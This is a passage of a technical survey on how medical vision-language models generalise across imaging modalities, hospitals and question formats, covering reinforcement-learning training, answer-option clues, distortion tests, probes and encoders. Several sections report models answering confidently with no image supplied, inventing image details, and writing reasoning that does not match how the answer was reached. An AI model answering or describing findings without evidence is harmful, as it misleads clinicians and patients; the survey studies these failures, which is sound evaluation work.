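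### Training without written reasoning

Lai and colleagues repeated their grid with a version of Med-R1 that had to answer with a letter alone and got no point for accuracy if it wrote anything else. Its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 69.9% for the version that wrote out its reasoning. It did better both on modalities it was trained on (98.4% against 96.7%) and on those it wasn't (68.8% against 66.1%). The exception was ultrasound, where models trained on other modalities scored 48% without written reasoning and 51% with it.

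The paper suggests that the model had no good examples of medical reasoning to learn from, so it relied on patterns from its general training. This can produce false or irrelevant explanations when the images and language are very different from those in that training. The written reasoning also became shorter during training, although nothing in the reward encouraged brevity.

Written reasoning had the opposite effect in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where GRPO reached 73.7% with it and 72.1% without it. The effect of written reasoning thus seems to depend on the base model or the details of training. A model that writes only an answer letter may still work through intermediate steps internally. But if most of the transfer remains without written explanations, it is unlikely to depend on them.

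The second grid gives another reason to doubt that transfer follows medical similarity. Among the copies not trained on CT, the one trained on OCT scored highest on CT, with 80.5%. Cross-sections of the retina cannot teach a model much about the organs in a CT scan, so it must have learned something more general, such as how to choose between the options. The same combination had scored 64.5% with written reasoning, and such a large difference between versions is a reason not to read much into any single cell of the grid.

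### Recombining modality, anatomy and task

A different approach examines which parts of the training data a model can reuse. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) study compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination of familiar elements, as when someone who knows white cats and black dogs recognises a black cat. They describe each dataset by its modality, body region and task.

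In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise cancer on CT scans and COVID-19 on X-rays, then tested it on COVID-19 on CT scans, a combination absent from the training data. Accuracy was 72%, up from 47% before training. Training on the same amount of data that shared no modality, body region or task with the test gave 46%.

Cai and colleagues tested 43 such combinations using Med-MAT, their collection of 106 datasets combined into 53 subsets. They chose LLaVA-v1.5-7B as their base model because its developers had published its training data, which contained few medical images. The table shows two of the largest gains and two failures.

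| Related training data | Test | Before training | After unrelated training | After related training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of bones, CT of the brain | X-rays of the brain | 49% | 49% | 91% |
| CT of the brain, X-rays of the lungs | CT of the lungs | 47% | 50% | 81% |
| X-rays of the lungs, CT of the brain | X-rays of the brain | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| X-rays of bones, CT of the lungs | X-rays of the lungs | 30% | 32% | 28% |

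Cai and colleagues count 37 of the 43 combinations as successes, but many of the gains are small. Related training beat the better of the two comparisons by a median of six points, and by at least ten points in 15 cases. Eleven of those 15 were among the 16 combinations that required the model to carry a body region or task from one modality to another, and one was among the 14 in which all the data had the same modality. These results are better evidence of cross-domain transfer than the Med-R1 grid, because the control with unrelated data measures how much a model gains from the question format alone, which was usually little.

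Cai and colleagues then checked whether all three elements mattered. They kept the amount of training data constant and removed everything that shared the test data's modality, then did the same for its region and its task. Each removal reduced accuracy considerably on the two datasets they tried. Adding more varied unrelated data barely helped. But some transfer remained after each removal, and they conclude that recombination is only one of the ways these models generalise.

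Related data may also help by teaching the wording of the answers. Training on COVID-19 X-rays teaches a model to answer "COVID-19", which training on unrelated data does not. The gains were smaller with newer base models. Across eight combinations, related training changed accuracy by −3 to +11 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and by −2 to +22 points for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

*CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three-part description to just five combinations: classification and segmentation (outlining an abnormality) on chest X-rays, both tasks on brain MRI, and classification on lung CT. For segmentation, the model had to choose the correct outline from four options. The table gives classification accuracy, averaged over two base models.

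| Training data | Elements shared with the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Two | 83.2% |
| Unrelated | One at most | 48.7% |
| Zero overlap | None | 58.1% |

The first two rows fit the idea of recombination. In the last row, the model had seen none of the three elements, so it had nothing to recombine, although Singh and colleagues regard its score of 58.1% as a sign of robust compositional reasoning. That score is also nine points higher than with unrelated data, even though unrelated data could share more with the test. Something else, perhaps the difficulty of the questions in each split, must have affected the results. The benefit of related data is not limited to VLMs, since an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier dropped from 70.3% with related data to 48.7% with unrelated data.

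CrossMed provides little evidence about new modalities because it has only five combinations. For chest X-rays and brain MRI, the related data can be the same kind of image with a different task, and the brain scans for both tasks come from the same collection. No other combination shares two elements with lung CT unless "chest" and "lung" count as one region. Singh and colleagues presumably counted them as one, because they report 72.0% on lung CT after related training and 50.1% after unrelated training. If so, this is their clearest evidence of transfer between modalities, from chest X-rays to CT.

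### Reasoning learned from text alone

The experiments above changed which images the model trained on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*, used only text for the additional training. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could already process images, and fine-tuned it on 114,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science with long worked solutions by the language model DeepSeek-R1. They then applied GRPO to 57,000 mathematics problems. Any improvement on medical images after this must come from better use of the visual abilities and knowledge the model already had.

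The table shows three tests with medical images. The first model went through both stages of training, the second was trained only on the worked solutions, and the third was trained only with GRPO on mathematics.

| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 947 | 41.8% | 45.7% |
| Health questions in MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark | 286 | 34.3% | 37.9% |
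| OmniMedVQA | 1,000 | 57.4% | 58.4% |

The model answered about 37 more of the journal's questions correctly, which is reasonable evidence that some reasoning skill carried over. It gained about ten correct answers on each of the other two tests, which could be luck. Liu and colleagues checked that the model kept its lead on general benchmarks after they removed questions it could answer without the image, but they did not repeat this check on the medical benchmarks.

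Training on medical text helped slightly more than training on mathematics. When Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to written medical exam questions instead, accuracy on OmniMedVQA rose to 59.2%. So the best results on medical images came from medical knowledge as well as general reasoning. X-Reasoner's developers concluded the same and built a medical version by training the model further on exam questions.

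These small gains make it less likely that reasoning explains Med-R1's 28-point improvement on unfamiliar modalities. Most OmniMedVQA questions require the model to recognise something in an image, so long chains of reasoning add little. The comparison is loose, however, because X-Reasoner's base model was larger and started from a much higher score.

### Clues in the answer options

The correct answers in OmniMedVQA are labels from real datasets, but GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the incorrect options, and some are easy to rule out. In an example published by Lai and colleagues, Med-R1 is given a CT scan of the abdomen and has to choose between pneumonia, sinusitis, osteoporosis and urolithiasis (urinary stones). Recognising the abdomen is enough to exclude pneumonia and sinusitis. Med-R1 correctly chose urolithiasis, but its written reasoning described the abnormality as not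 immediately clear and then mentioned a large, dense mass.

Pan and colleagues found the same strategy in MedVLM-R1. Given an MRI scan of a spine, the model rejected stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because the image showed neither organ, then picked the right answer from the remaining two without giving a reason. They call this the "process of elimination" and acknowledge that the model may be using it in place of medical knowledge. A model can learn this strategy on MRI and use it on any modality in which it can recognise the body region, so the strategy could produce the kind of broad, uneven improvement seen in the Med-R1 grid.

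Singh and colleagues measured how much easy options can matter by replacing the wrong options in CrossMed with more plausible ones:

| Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 83.2% |
| Labels from the same body region | 66.3% |
| Labels from the same modality | 60.1% |
| Labels matching in modality, region and task | 41.0% |

Choosing between similar diseases is harder, so the drop from 83.2% to 41.0% does not show that the first score was entirely due to clues. But radiologists have to make such choices, so the lower score is more relevant to clinical use. The headline accuracy of 83.2% came from the easiest of these four tests.

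Wording can reveal the correct answer even when all the options are medically plausible. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six other medical benchmarks. The correct option in these was sometimes noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. They edited the options to remove such clues while keeping the image and the correct answer. Removing differences in length lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 questions. Removing conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing telltale descriptions of place or direction lowered it by 4.8 points.

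Med-MAT is less open to this objection. Its wrong options are other labels from the same subset, so they fit the modality, region and task. Its test sets also contain equal numbers of each label, so a model cannot gain by favouring common answers. The rise from 47% to 72% for COVID-19 on CT is therefore more convincing than an equal rise on OmniMedVQA would be.

### Better answers or better reading of images

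A small base model can also do badly at first because it handles the question format poorly. Before training, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 38.6% on MRI questions in Lai and colleagues' test but 61.7% in Pan and colleagues' test, although both tests drew on OmniMedVQA. Pan and colleagues also used questions from other sources, and the prompts may have differed. The 23-point gap is almost as large as the average gain from training on another modality.

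Stronger base models gained less, as one would expect if training mainly removed an initial disadvantage. When Lai and colleagues applied GRPO without written reasoning, Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 38.1% to 72.5% over the whole grid of training and test modalities, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 54.2% to 72.6%. Zero-shot RadFM scored 29.5% on the same eight modalities, which is about what guessing gives on similar questions. The answer format may again be part of the reason.

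Liu and colleagues found a clear format effect. After training on long worked solutions, their model never finished about 17% of its answers to written medical exam questions, often because it kept rechecking its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.9% without adding any medical knowledge.

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of a model's image features separately from the accuracy of its answers. They used MedMNIST, a set of 12 classification tasks in radiology, microscopy and photography of the skin and eyes. On blood cells, a linear probe on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.2%, but the whole model chose the correct cell type from a list only 13.2% of the time, no better than guessing. OctoMed, a version with extensive supervised medical training, scored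 76.0% on the same questions, with the same probe score of 96.2%. For this task, training improved the use of existing image features. MedCLIP's image features also transferred better than the link between those features and text.

The failure on chest X-rays was of a different kind. On 14 common findings, the probe itself scored only 13% to 17%, while a specialised image model scored 97%. Because a patient can have several findings at once, the 97% may reflect more lenient scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the image encoder does miss the findings, rewarding better answers cannot help much.

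Jeddi and colleagues then applied GRPO to one task from each of the three groups. Accuracy rose on the training task and usually on closely related ones, such as the same organs seen from a different direction, but it hardly changed across modalities. They also had the model answer each question 16 times and counted how often at least one answer was right. This figure sometimes fell after GRPO, especially for the model without medical fine-tuning. GRPO therefore seems mainly to make a model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already produce, and it can make its answers less varied.

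The contrast with Med-R1 may come from the answer options. In MedMNIST, they are all real classes from the same dataset, so recognising the body region does not help. The stronger base model may be another reason. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO teaches a general ability to read medical images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found that higher accuracy accompanied less use of the image in one model trained with reinforcement learning.

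The training method still matters. GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar modalities in all three direct comparisons, with the same base model each time. Its limits are clearest outside multiple-choice tests. Pan and colleagues report that MedVLM-R1 did much worse on open questions, and that it failed on microscope slides and OCT. Radiologists write reports without a list of four answers to choose from, which is closer to answering an open question than to any test in these experiments.

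## Tests that alter the image or look inside the model

A benchmark score shows how often a model was right, but not why. A model may get the right answer from the wording of the question, or miss a finding that its image encoder captured. Researchers can separate these causes by distorting the image, removing it, or fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal states. The results cast doubt on many scores, because leading models keep most of their accuracy on some medical question sets when they receive no image.

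### Noise, blur and other distortions

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces MediMeta-C, a test that applies seven distortions, each at five strengths, to images from five modalities. The distortions are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and pixelation. The paper also uses MedMNIST-C, an older collection of distorted low-resolution images.

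Their main measure, mean corruption error (mCE), compares a model's errors with those of ordinary CLIP. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on distortion $c$ at strength $s$, then

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{100}{7}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_{s,c}}$$

The score is a model's error rate as a percentage of CLIP's, so CLIP scores 100 and lower is better. A model that gets 30% of images wrong where CLIP gets 40% wrong scores 75. The table shows MedCLIP's results on MediMeta-C. The second column makes the same comparison on undistorted images.

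| Images | Relative error, undistorted | mCE | Accuracy, undistorted | Accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 105 | 107 | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Mammograms | 78 | 74 | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 94 | 97 | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Retinal photographs | 212 | 227 | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Retinal OCT | 84 | 94 | 36.7% | 29.3% |

Distortions lowered MedCLIP's accuracy on retinal photographs by only about two points. Its mCE of 227 mostly reflects poor performance on the original images, where its relative error was already 212, rather than extreme sensitivity to noise.

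The comparison with CLIP is also misleading. CLIP scored 78% on the retinal photographs and 79% on the distorted versions, probably because it gave almost every image the same answer and about 79% of the images belong to that class. BiomedCLIP scored 21% on both, which is what a model would get if it always gave the other answer. Distorting the images doesn't affect the accuracy of a model that ignores them, so a stable score is evidence of robustness only if the model could do the task on the original images.

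MedCLIP could do one of the MedMNIST-C tasks, separating pneumonia from normal chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 80% on the undistorted images and averaged 53% on the distorted ones. Brightness changes hardly affected accuracy (79%), but pixelation cut it to 38%. MedCLIP's mCE on this task was 90, better than CLIP's, despite the average drop of 27 points in accuracy.

Imam and colleagues then tried to make a more robust model, RobustMedCLIP. Its main version starts from BiomedCLIP rather than MedCLIP. They tuned the image encoder with LoRA on 10% of the undistorted training images from each modality. They call this few-shot tuning, although 10% of the OCT set is about 9,000 images.

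RobustMedCLIP beat CLIP on eight of the ten distorted sets but failed on both sets of retinal photographs, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 134 on each. On one of these, which has five grades of disease, it scored only 13% even on undistorted images, so distortion was not the main problem.

Most of the improvement came from learning the tasks. On undistorted blood cells, accuracy rose from 9% to 80%, but distortion still cut it to 43%. The same tuning barely helped a version that started from MedCLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. That version reached 17% on undistorted blood cells, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight classes. Imam and colleagues argue that varied modalities matter more than the number of images, but they varied only the number, so they did not test this claim.

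### Why noise is not a new hospital

A distortion test can isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy better than a test at another hospital, where many things change at once. In a distortion test, the patients and labels stay the same, so any drop must come from the change to the image.

This control is also the test's main weakness. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did worse in Indiana probably because they had learned to associate one hospital's images with disease. Adding the same noise to every image does not remove that association, so a network that relies on it could pass a noise test and still fail at the next hospital. Generic distortions such as blurring also do not reproduce the effects of a different detector, a patient lying down or a manufacturer's contrast processing.

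A strongly distorted image may no longer contain the answer. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave three models the option to abstain. They increased noise or blur in 14 steps, ending with a black image. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images to be worth following as the distortion increased.

For each set of images, Hao and Floresca found the first distortion step at which MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers was no higher than a program could achieve by always giving the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still chose a medical answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the distortion. Some of these answers were correct, and some images may still have been readable, so the rate does not measure how often MedGemma invented a finding. It does show that MedGemma often failed to choose "don't know" as its overall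 reliability collapsed. They also cite MedQ-Deg, a test of 40 medical VLMs in which confidence stayed high while accuracy fell.

### Answering without any image

If a model answers correctly without the image, it must have guessed, remembered the answer, or had enough information in the question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with several benchmarks, including MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The table shows results for OpenAI's models.

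| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 NEJM questions that require the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |

The questions in the first two rows include a short case history, which can legitimately suggest a diagnosis, so these results do not prove that the model used a shortcut. The third row is more worrying because clinicians had agreed that the text of these 175 questions was not enough to answer them, yet GPT-5 did much better than the 20% expected from guessing. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%, so the clue had evidently come from the original set of options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because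 it usually refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image that nobody supplied. They asked models 200 questions about missing images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models described details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions such as melanoma without an image, though the researchers told it that one was attached. A failed upload in a hospital could also leave a model with a question but no image.

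Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. This ratio overstates how little the models rely on images when answers are easy to guess. On VQA-RAD's yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses without them would still get about 50% right, or about 71% of its original accuracy.

Their strongest evidence comes from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On held-out questions, the model beat the leading VLMs and exceeded radiologists' average score by more than ten points. The comparison was unequal because the small model had trained on this benchmark's questions. But it could not process images, so the wording must have given away many of the answers.

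### What a score without images can establish

A model can score well without images and still use them when it has them. Gu and colleagues tested image use more directly on 40 questions by replacing each image with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated its old answers and been right on at most about 17% of the altered questions, the share it had first got wrong. It therefore used many of the new images, although it also answered many of the altered questions wrongly.

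Removing every question that a model can answer without the image is not a complete solution either. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it. This eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the rest. Luck explains some of the removals, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also kept only questions that all three models had answered wrongly without the image, which helps to explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

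Publishing both scores for each question set is more informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the image added between 1 and 77 points of accuracy across ten domains, so an average over domains can hide sets on which images hardly matter. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a control that uses such an instruction can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

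A model that answers from the wording of the question will appear to generalise perfectly to a new scanner, because the scanner doesn't affect the wording. A stable score on questions about another hospital's images is therefore convincing evidence of generalisation only if the model scores much lower without the images.

### Detecting a missing or mismatched image

Software can check whether an image fits a question before releasing the model's answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,004 cases from ten domains. A quarter of the cases had the right image, a quarter had another image from the same domain, a quarter had one from a different domain, and a quarter had a black image.

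Without a detector, the 14 VLMs answered when they should have declined in 57% to 75% of all cases. Three quarters of the cases had no suitable image, so a rate of 75% means that a model never declined to answer in those cases. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 reached 73%.

The detector compares parts of the image with the question at successive layers of a CLIP encoder. If the image fits the question, the similarity should rise in the later layers. This method alone cut the rate of wrongly released answers to 7.5%. Adding other signals, including the VLM's own judgement of whether the image fits, lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

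The combined detector did much worse on chest X-rays when Miah and colleagues left ReXVQA out of its training, wrongly accepting 24.4% of all ReXVQA cases. A question was paired with the wrong chest X-ray in 25% of cases, so the detector may have accepted nearly all of these and rejected nearly all the others it should have. The layer comparison supports this interpretation, because its AUC for telling right from wrong chest X-rays was 0.497, about the same as guessing. A question such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" fits any chest X-ray, so this kind of software could catch a failed upload but probably not an X-ray from the wrong patient.

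### Reading answers from internal states

The opposite error is to underestimate a model because it words its answers badly or misuses what it has encoded. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) measured this in *MedProb* by fitting linear probes to generative models. They froze each model, gave it the image, question and options, and recorded its internal state at the last input token. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from that state, using up to 1,000 labelled questions. They repeated this for every layer and chose the best layer using separate validation data.

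The table shows accuracy averaged over three question sets: PathVQA (pathology), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology).

| Model | Normal prompting | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 57.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 66.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 73.4% | 84.6% |

Prompting used no labelled examples, so the probes had an advantage. In a fairer comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each dataset's full training data and fitted probes to them using part of the same data. The probes still scored 5 points higher on SLAKE and 11 points higher on VQA-RAD, but they did not score higher on PathVQA.

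Probes can also learn from the wording. Probes trained and tested on black images still scored 67% to 68% on SLAKE and 68% on VQA-RAD. Real images added about 15 points on SLAKE but only 7 or 8 on VQA-RAD. The published controls do not cover PathVQA, where the probes had their largest lead over prompting, so it is unclear how much of that lead depends on the images.

Medical training did not reliably improve probe accuracy. In six of 14 pairs of general models and their medical versions, the general model scored higher. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version was 4.9 points below Gemma, while the smaller MediX-R1 was 11.3 points above its base model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning explains MediX-R1's gain. MediX-R1 had also trained on questions from all three sets, which may have helped, but so had MedMO, which gained nothing.

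### Medical and general image encoders

In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) tested 21 image encoders without the rest of the model by fitting linear classifiers to their frozen features on eight kinds of medical image. The table shows accuracy for five of the encoders on four of these kinds.

| Encoder | Training | Brain MRI | Chest CT | Breast ultrasound | Skin |
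|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | General images and text | 95% | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| MedSigLIP | SigLIP with medical training | 97% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| CXR-CLIP | Chest X-rays and text | 85% | 76% | 70% | 61% |
| LLM2CLIP | General, with a language model as text encoder | 94% | 93% | 82% | 76% |
| DINOv2 | General images without text | 92% | 94% | 76% | 77% |

Takeda and Sakai conclude that a better text encoder matters more than intensive training on medical images. Their main evidence is LLM2CLIP, which had no specialised medical training but matched or beat several medical models. A stronger text encoder could improve image features because contrastive training shapes the two together.

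The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the encoders also differ in architecture and training data. DINOv2, which was trained without text, did about as well as LLM2CLIP on CT and skin images. MedSigLIP beat SigLIP on all eight datasets, by 13 points on retinal images, so medical training can help when it covers many modalities. CXR-CLIP had the lowest or joint lowest accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, including chest X-rays. This is consistent with MedCLIP's weak results on unfamiliar images and suggests that narrow training is a larger problem than medical training itself.

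The features also captured text printed on the images. Some breast ultrasound scans carried the words "Breast" or "Axilla" (armpit), and all the VLMs grouped these scans by word. Takeda and Sakai mapped which parts of an image affected one classifier's decision, and the words stood out. Such a classifier could score well at hospitals that label their scans the same way but fail elsewhere.

### Information that a model has but may not use

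Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information it detects to produce an answer. The same caveat applies to the traces of an image's source that Bouaziz and colleagues found in embeddings. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be spread over several layers or stored in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

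To test whether a model uses information in its internal state, researchers would have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. They could, for example, shift it in the direction that a probe associates with pleural effusion. If the model still gave the same answers, it would probably not be relying on that signal.

Hao and Floresca's probes predicted whether MedGemma would answer or abstain on degraded images with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.99. A warning system could use this signal without proof that it caused the decision. However, Hao and Floresca trained the probes on what MedGemma did, not on what it should have done, so even a perfect probe would not detect that MedGemma was answering from an image too poor to support an answer.

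## Whether broader training removes the narrowness

MedCLIP and RadFM may fail on unfamiliar images and questions more because of their narrow training data than because of their design. Developers have since trained models on far more varied data, and these models do much better on the added modalities. There is little evidence that broader training helps with a modality still missing from the data. Recent models are also much better at recognising a body part than at naming the disease in it.

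### How contrastive models gained modalities

BiomedCLIP learned from biomedical papers, so its training mix of X-rays, slides and eye photographs depends on what scientists publish. UniMed-CLIP (2024) also uses image collections that have labels but no text, and a language model turns the labels into captions.

MMKD-CLIP learns partly from other models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise*, first trained it with the usual contrastive method on 2.9 million image-text pairs covering 26 types of image. They then computed embeddings for the same data with nine existing medical models, including MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMed-CLIP. In a second stage, called distillation, they trained MMKD-CLIP to reproduce these embeddings. It could acquire some of a pathology model's skill with slides this way, without access to that model's training data.

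In zero-shot tests on 38 datasets, published in June 2025, MMKD-CLIP had the highest average AUC in seven of nine modalities, all except ultrasound and skin images. It beat the next best model by 3.3 points on X-rays and 2.5 on pathology slides, but by less than 1.3 points in the five other modalities it led. It ranked first or second on 24 of the datasets. Wang and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms all teacher models", which is too strong, but it does perform well across most modalities.

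The newest of these designs gives each modality its own part of the network. In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) send every image through shared components and, at some layers, through an "expert" for its modality. If $x$ is the input to such a layer and $m$ is the modality, the output is

$$\text{output}(x,m)=s(x)+f_m(x)$$

Here $s$ is the shared component and $f_m$ is the expert. The software must be given the modality in advance, which is rarely a problem in a hospital. The core model covers seven modalities. It was first trained to fill in hidden parts of 19.4 million images without text, then trained on 3.2 million image-text pairs.

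The developers later added experts for retinal photographs and OCT scans, and kept the rest of the network fixed. X-rays never pass through the new experts, so their embeddings do not change.

### Where the scores stay low

The table gives zero-shot results from October 2026 for seven of the 11 test sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so guessing scores one divided by the number of classes. ConceptCLIP, another medical contrastive model, had the second-highest average.

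| Test set | Task | Guessing | BiomedCLIP | UniMed-CLIP | ConceptCLIP | Bappy and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.143 | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.389 | 0.819 |
| LC25000 | Lung and colon slides | 0.200 | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| SARS-CoV-2 CT | COVID-19 on CT | 0.500 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.743 |
| Pneumonia | Children's chest X-rays | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.786 | 0.859 | 0.722 |
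| APTOS | Grades of diabetic eye disease | 0.200 | 0.377 | 0.447 | 0.457 | 0.589 |
| ColorFundus10 | Retinal photographs | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.460 |
| PanNuke | 19 tissues on slides | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.246 |

Over all 11 sets, the new model averaged 0.674 and ConceptCLIP 0.594. Almost half of that lead comes from the skin images in HAM10000. Without them, the averages would be 0.659 and 0.614.

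The best score on PanNuke, which tests whether a model can recognise the tissue on a slide, is still only 0.246. Pathology supplied 1.1 million of the new model's image-text pairs, more than any other modality, so a shortage of slides cannot be the reason. The reason may be that the captions describe disease more often than they name the organ.

The low score on ColorFundus10 has a different cause. A linear probe on the same model's image features reached 0.712, compared with 0.460 for prompts, so the features contain much more information about eye disease than the prompts use. MedCLIP had the same weakness on unfamiliar images, but this model has it even though its expert for retinal photographs was trained on 88,000 image-text pairs.

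### Transfer or exposure

The skin result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears, because the training and test images came from the same source. The new model trained on about 543,000 images from the ISIC archive, which also includes HAM10000, with captions generated from the archive's metadata. Bappy and colleagues excluded the images they could identify as belonging to the test set, so memorised images probably explain little of the score. But if the metadata included diagnoses, as seems likely, the model had effectively trained as a skin-disease classifier on closely related images. Its zero-shot score of 0.819 is slightly higher than the 0.797 of a linear probe trained on labelled HAM10000 images.

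Testing the seven-modality core on a type of image it has not trained on measures transfer more directly. Bappy and colleagues measured how well the model matched 588 retinal photographs with their captions. They averaged the rates at which the correct match ranked first, in the top ten and in the top 50. Random guessing would score about 3.5%.

| Images | Before training on them | After training on them |
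|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 5.2% | 20.2% |
| OCT | 4.3% | 13.6% |

The core was barely better than guessing on retinal photographs and OCT scans, despite training on millions of image-text pairs from other modalities. It improved only after training on 20,000 retinal pairs and 16,000 OCT pairs. This supports the view that performance depends more on exposure to a modality than on transfer from others, but the scores before this added training may understate what transferred. Each new expert started as a copy of the shared component, so adding its output may have distorted the embeddings until training corrected it. A linear probe on the core's own features would have been a fairer test of transfer.

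The evidence for transfer between hospitals is better. All the X-rays with text in the new model's training came from Stanford, yet it scored 35.9% at matching OpenI X-rays from Indiana with their reports, where chance is about 0.5%. UniMed-CLIP scored 22.0% and BiomedCLIP 2.6%. Bouaziz and colleagues' contrastive model was close to chance at a similar task, but the new model's score shows that retrieval at a new hospital is not always poor.

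It is unclear how much the experts themselves contribute. In a smaller experiment with matched data, adding experts raised average zero-shot accuracy from 0.298 to 0.342, but the version with experts also had more parameters, and neither version was trained for long. Both scored at or below chance on HAM10000 even though their training included skin images, so brief training on a modality is not enough.

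### Open medical models on unfamiliar questions

MedGPT-oss, a 20-billion-parameter generative model, was trained on about 27 million examples from radiology, pathology and text. In 2026, its developers, Zhang and colleagues, compared it with larger open medical models. Except for SLAKE, none of the question sets in the table were part of its training data.

| Question set | Questions | MedGPT-oss, 20B | Hulu-Med, 32B | Lingshu, 32B | MedGemma, 27B |
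|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | 2,000 | 49.2% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| MedFrameQA | 2,851 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| MMMU-Med | 175 | 61.5% | 57.7% | 59.4% | 47.4% |
| MMMU-Pro-Med, ten options | 286 | 39.9% | 37.4% | 43.5% | 36.7% |
| SLAKE | 836 | 71.5% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 56.0% |

The 15-point lead on MedXpertQA is far too large to be luck, whereas the lead on MedFrameQA is about five questions. But GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on MedXpertQA without any images, so an accuracy of 49.2% with images does not require much skill in reading them. MedGPT-oss's language model comes from OpenAI and is strong at reasoning, which may help, but MedGPT-oss led by just two points on the text-only part of MedXpertQA. Running MedGPT-oss on the image-based part without the images would show where its advantage comes from.

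The developers call these tests out-of-distribution, which is true of the question sets but not of the types of image. The training data, which included 18.5 million examples from a collection called MedTrinity, already covered the main types of medical image. The results are therefore evidence that the model can handle new questions about familiar types of image. Zhang and colleagues also counted any reply that did not match a listed option as wrong, which may have lowered some competitors' scores for reasons unrelated to medicine.

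Writing a full report is harder. *RadMatch*, published in September 2026, compares reports finding by finding and uses a fixed report describing a normal scan as a control. It tested 13 models on CT, including RadFM and MedGemma, and most did worse than the control. To beat the control, a model has to detect more real abnormalities than it invents. The CT models found at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report.

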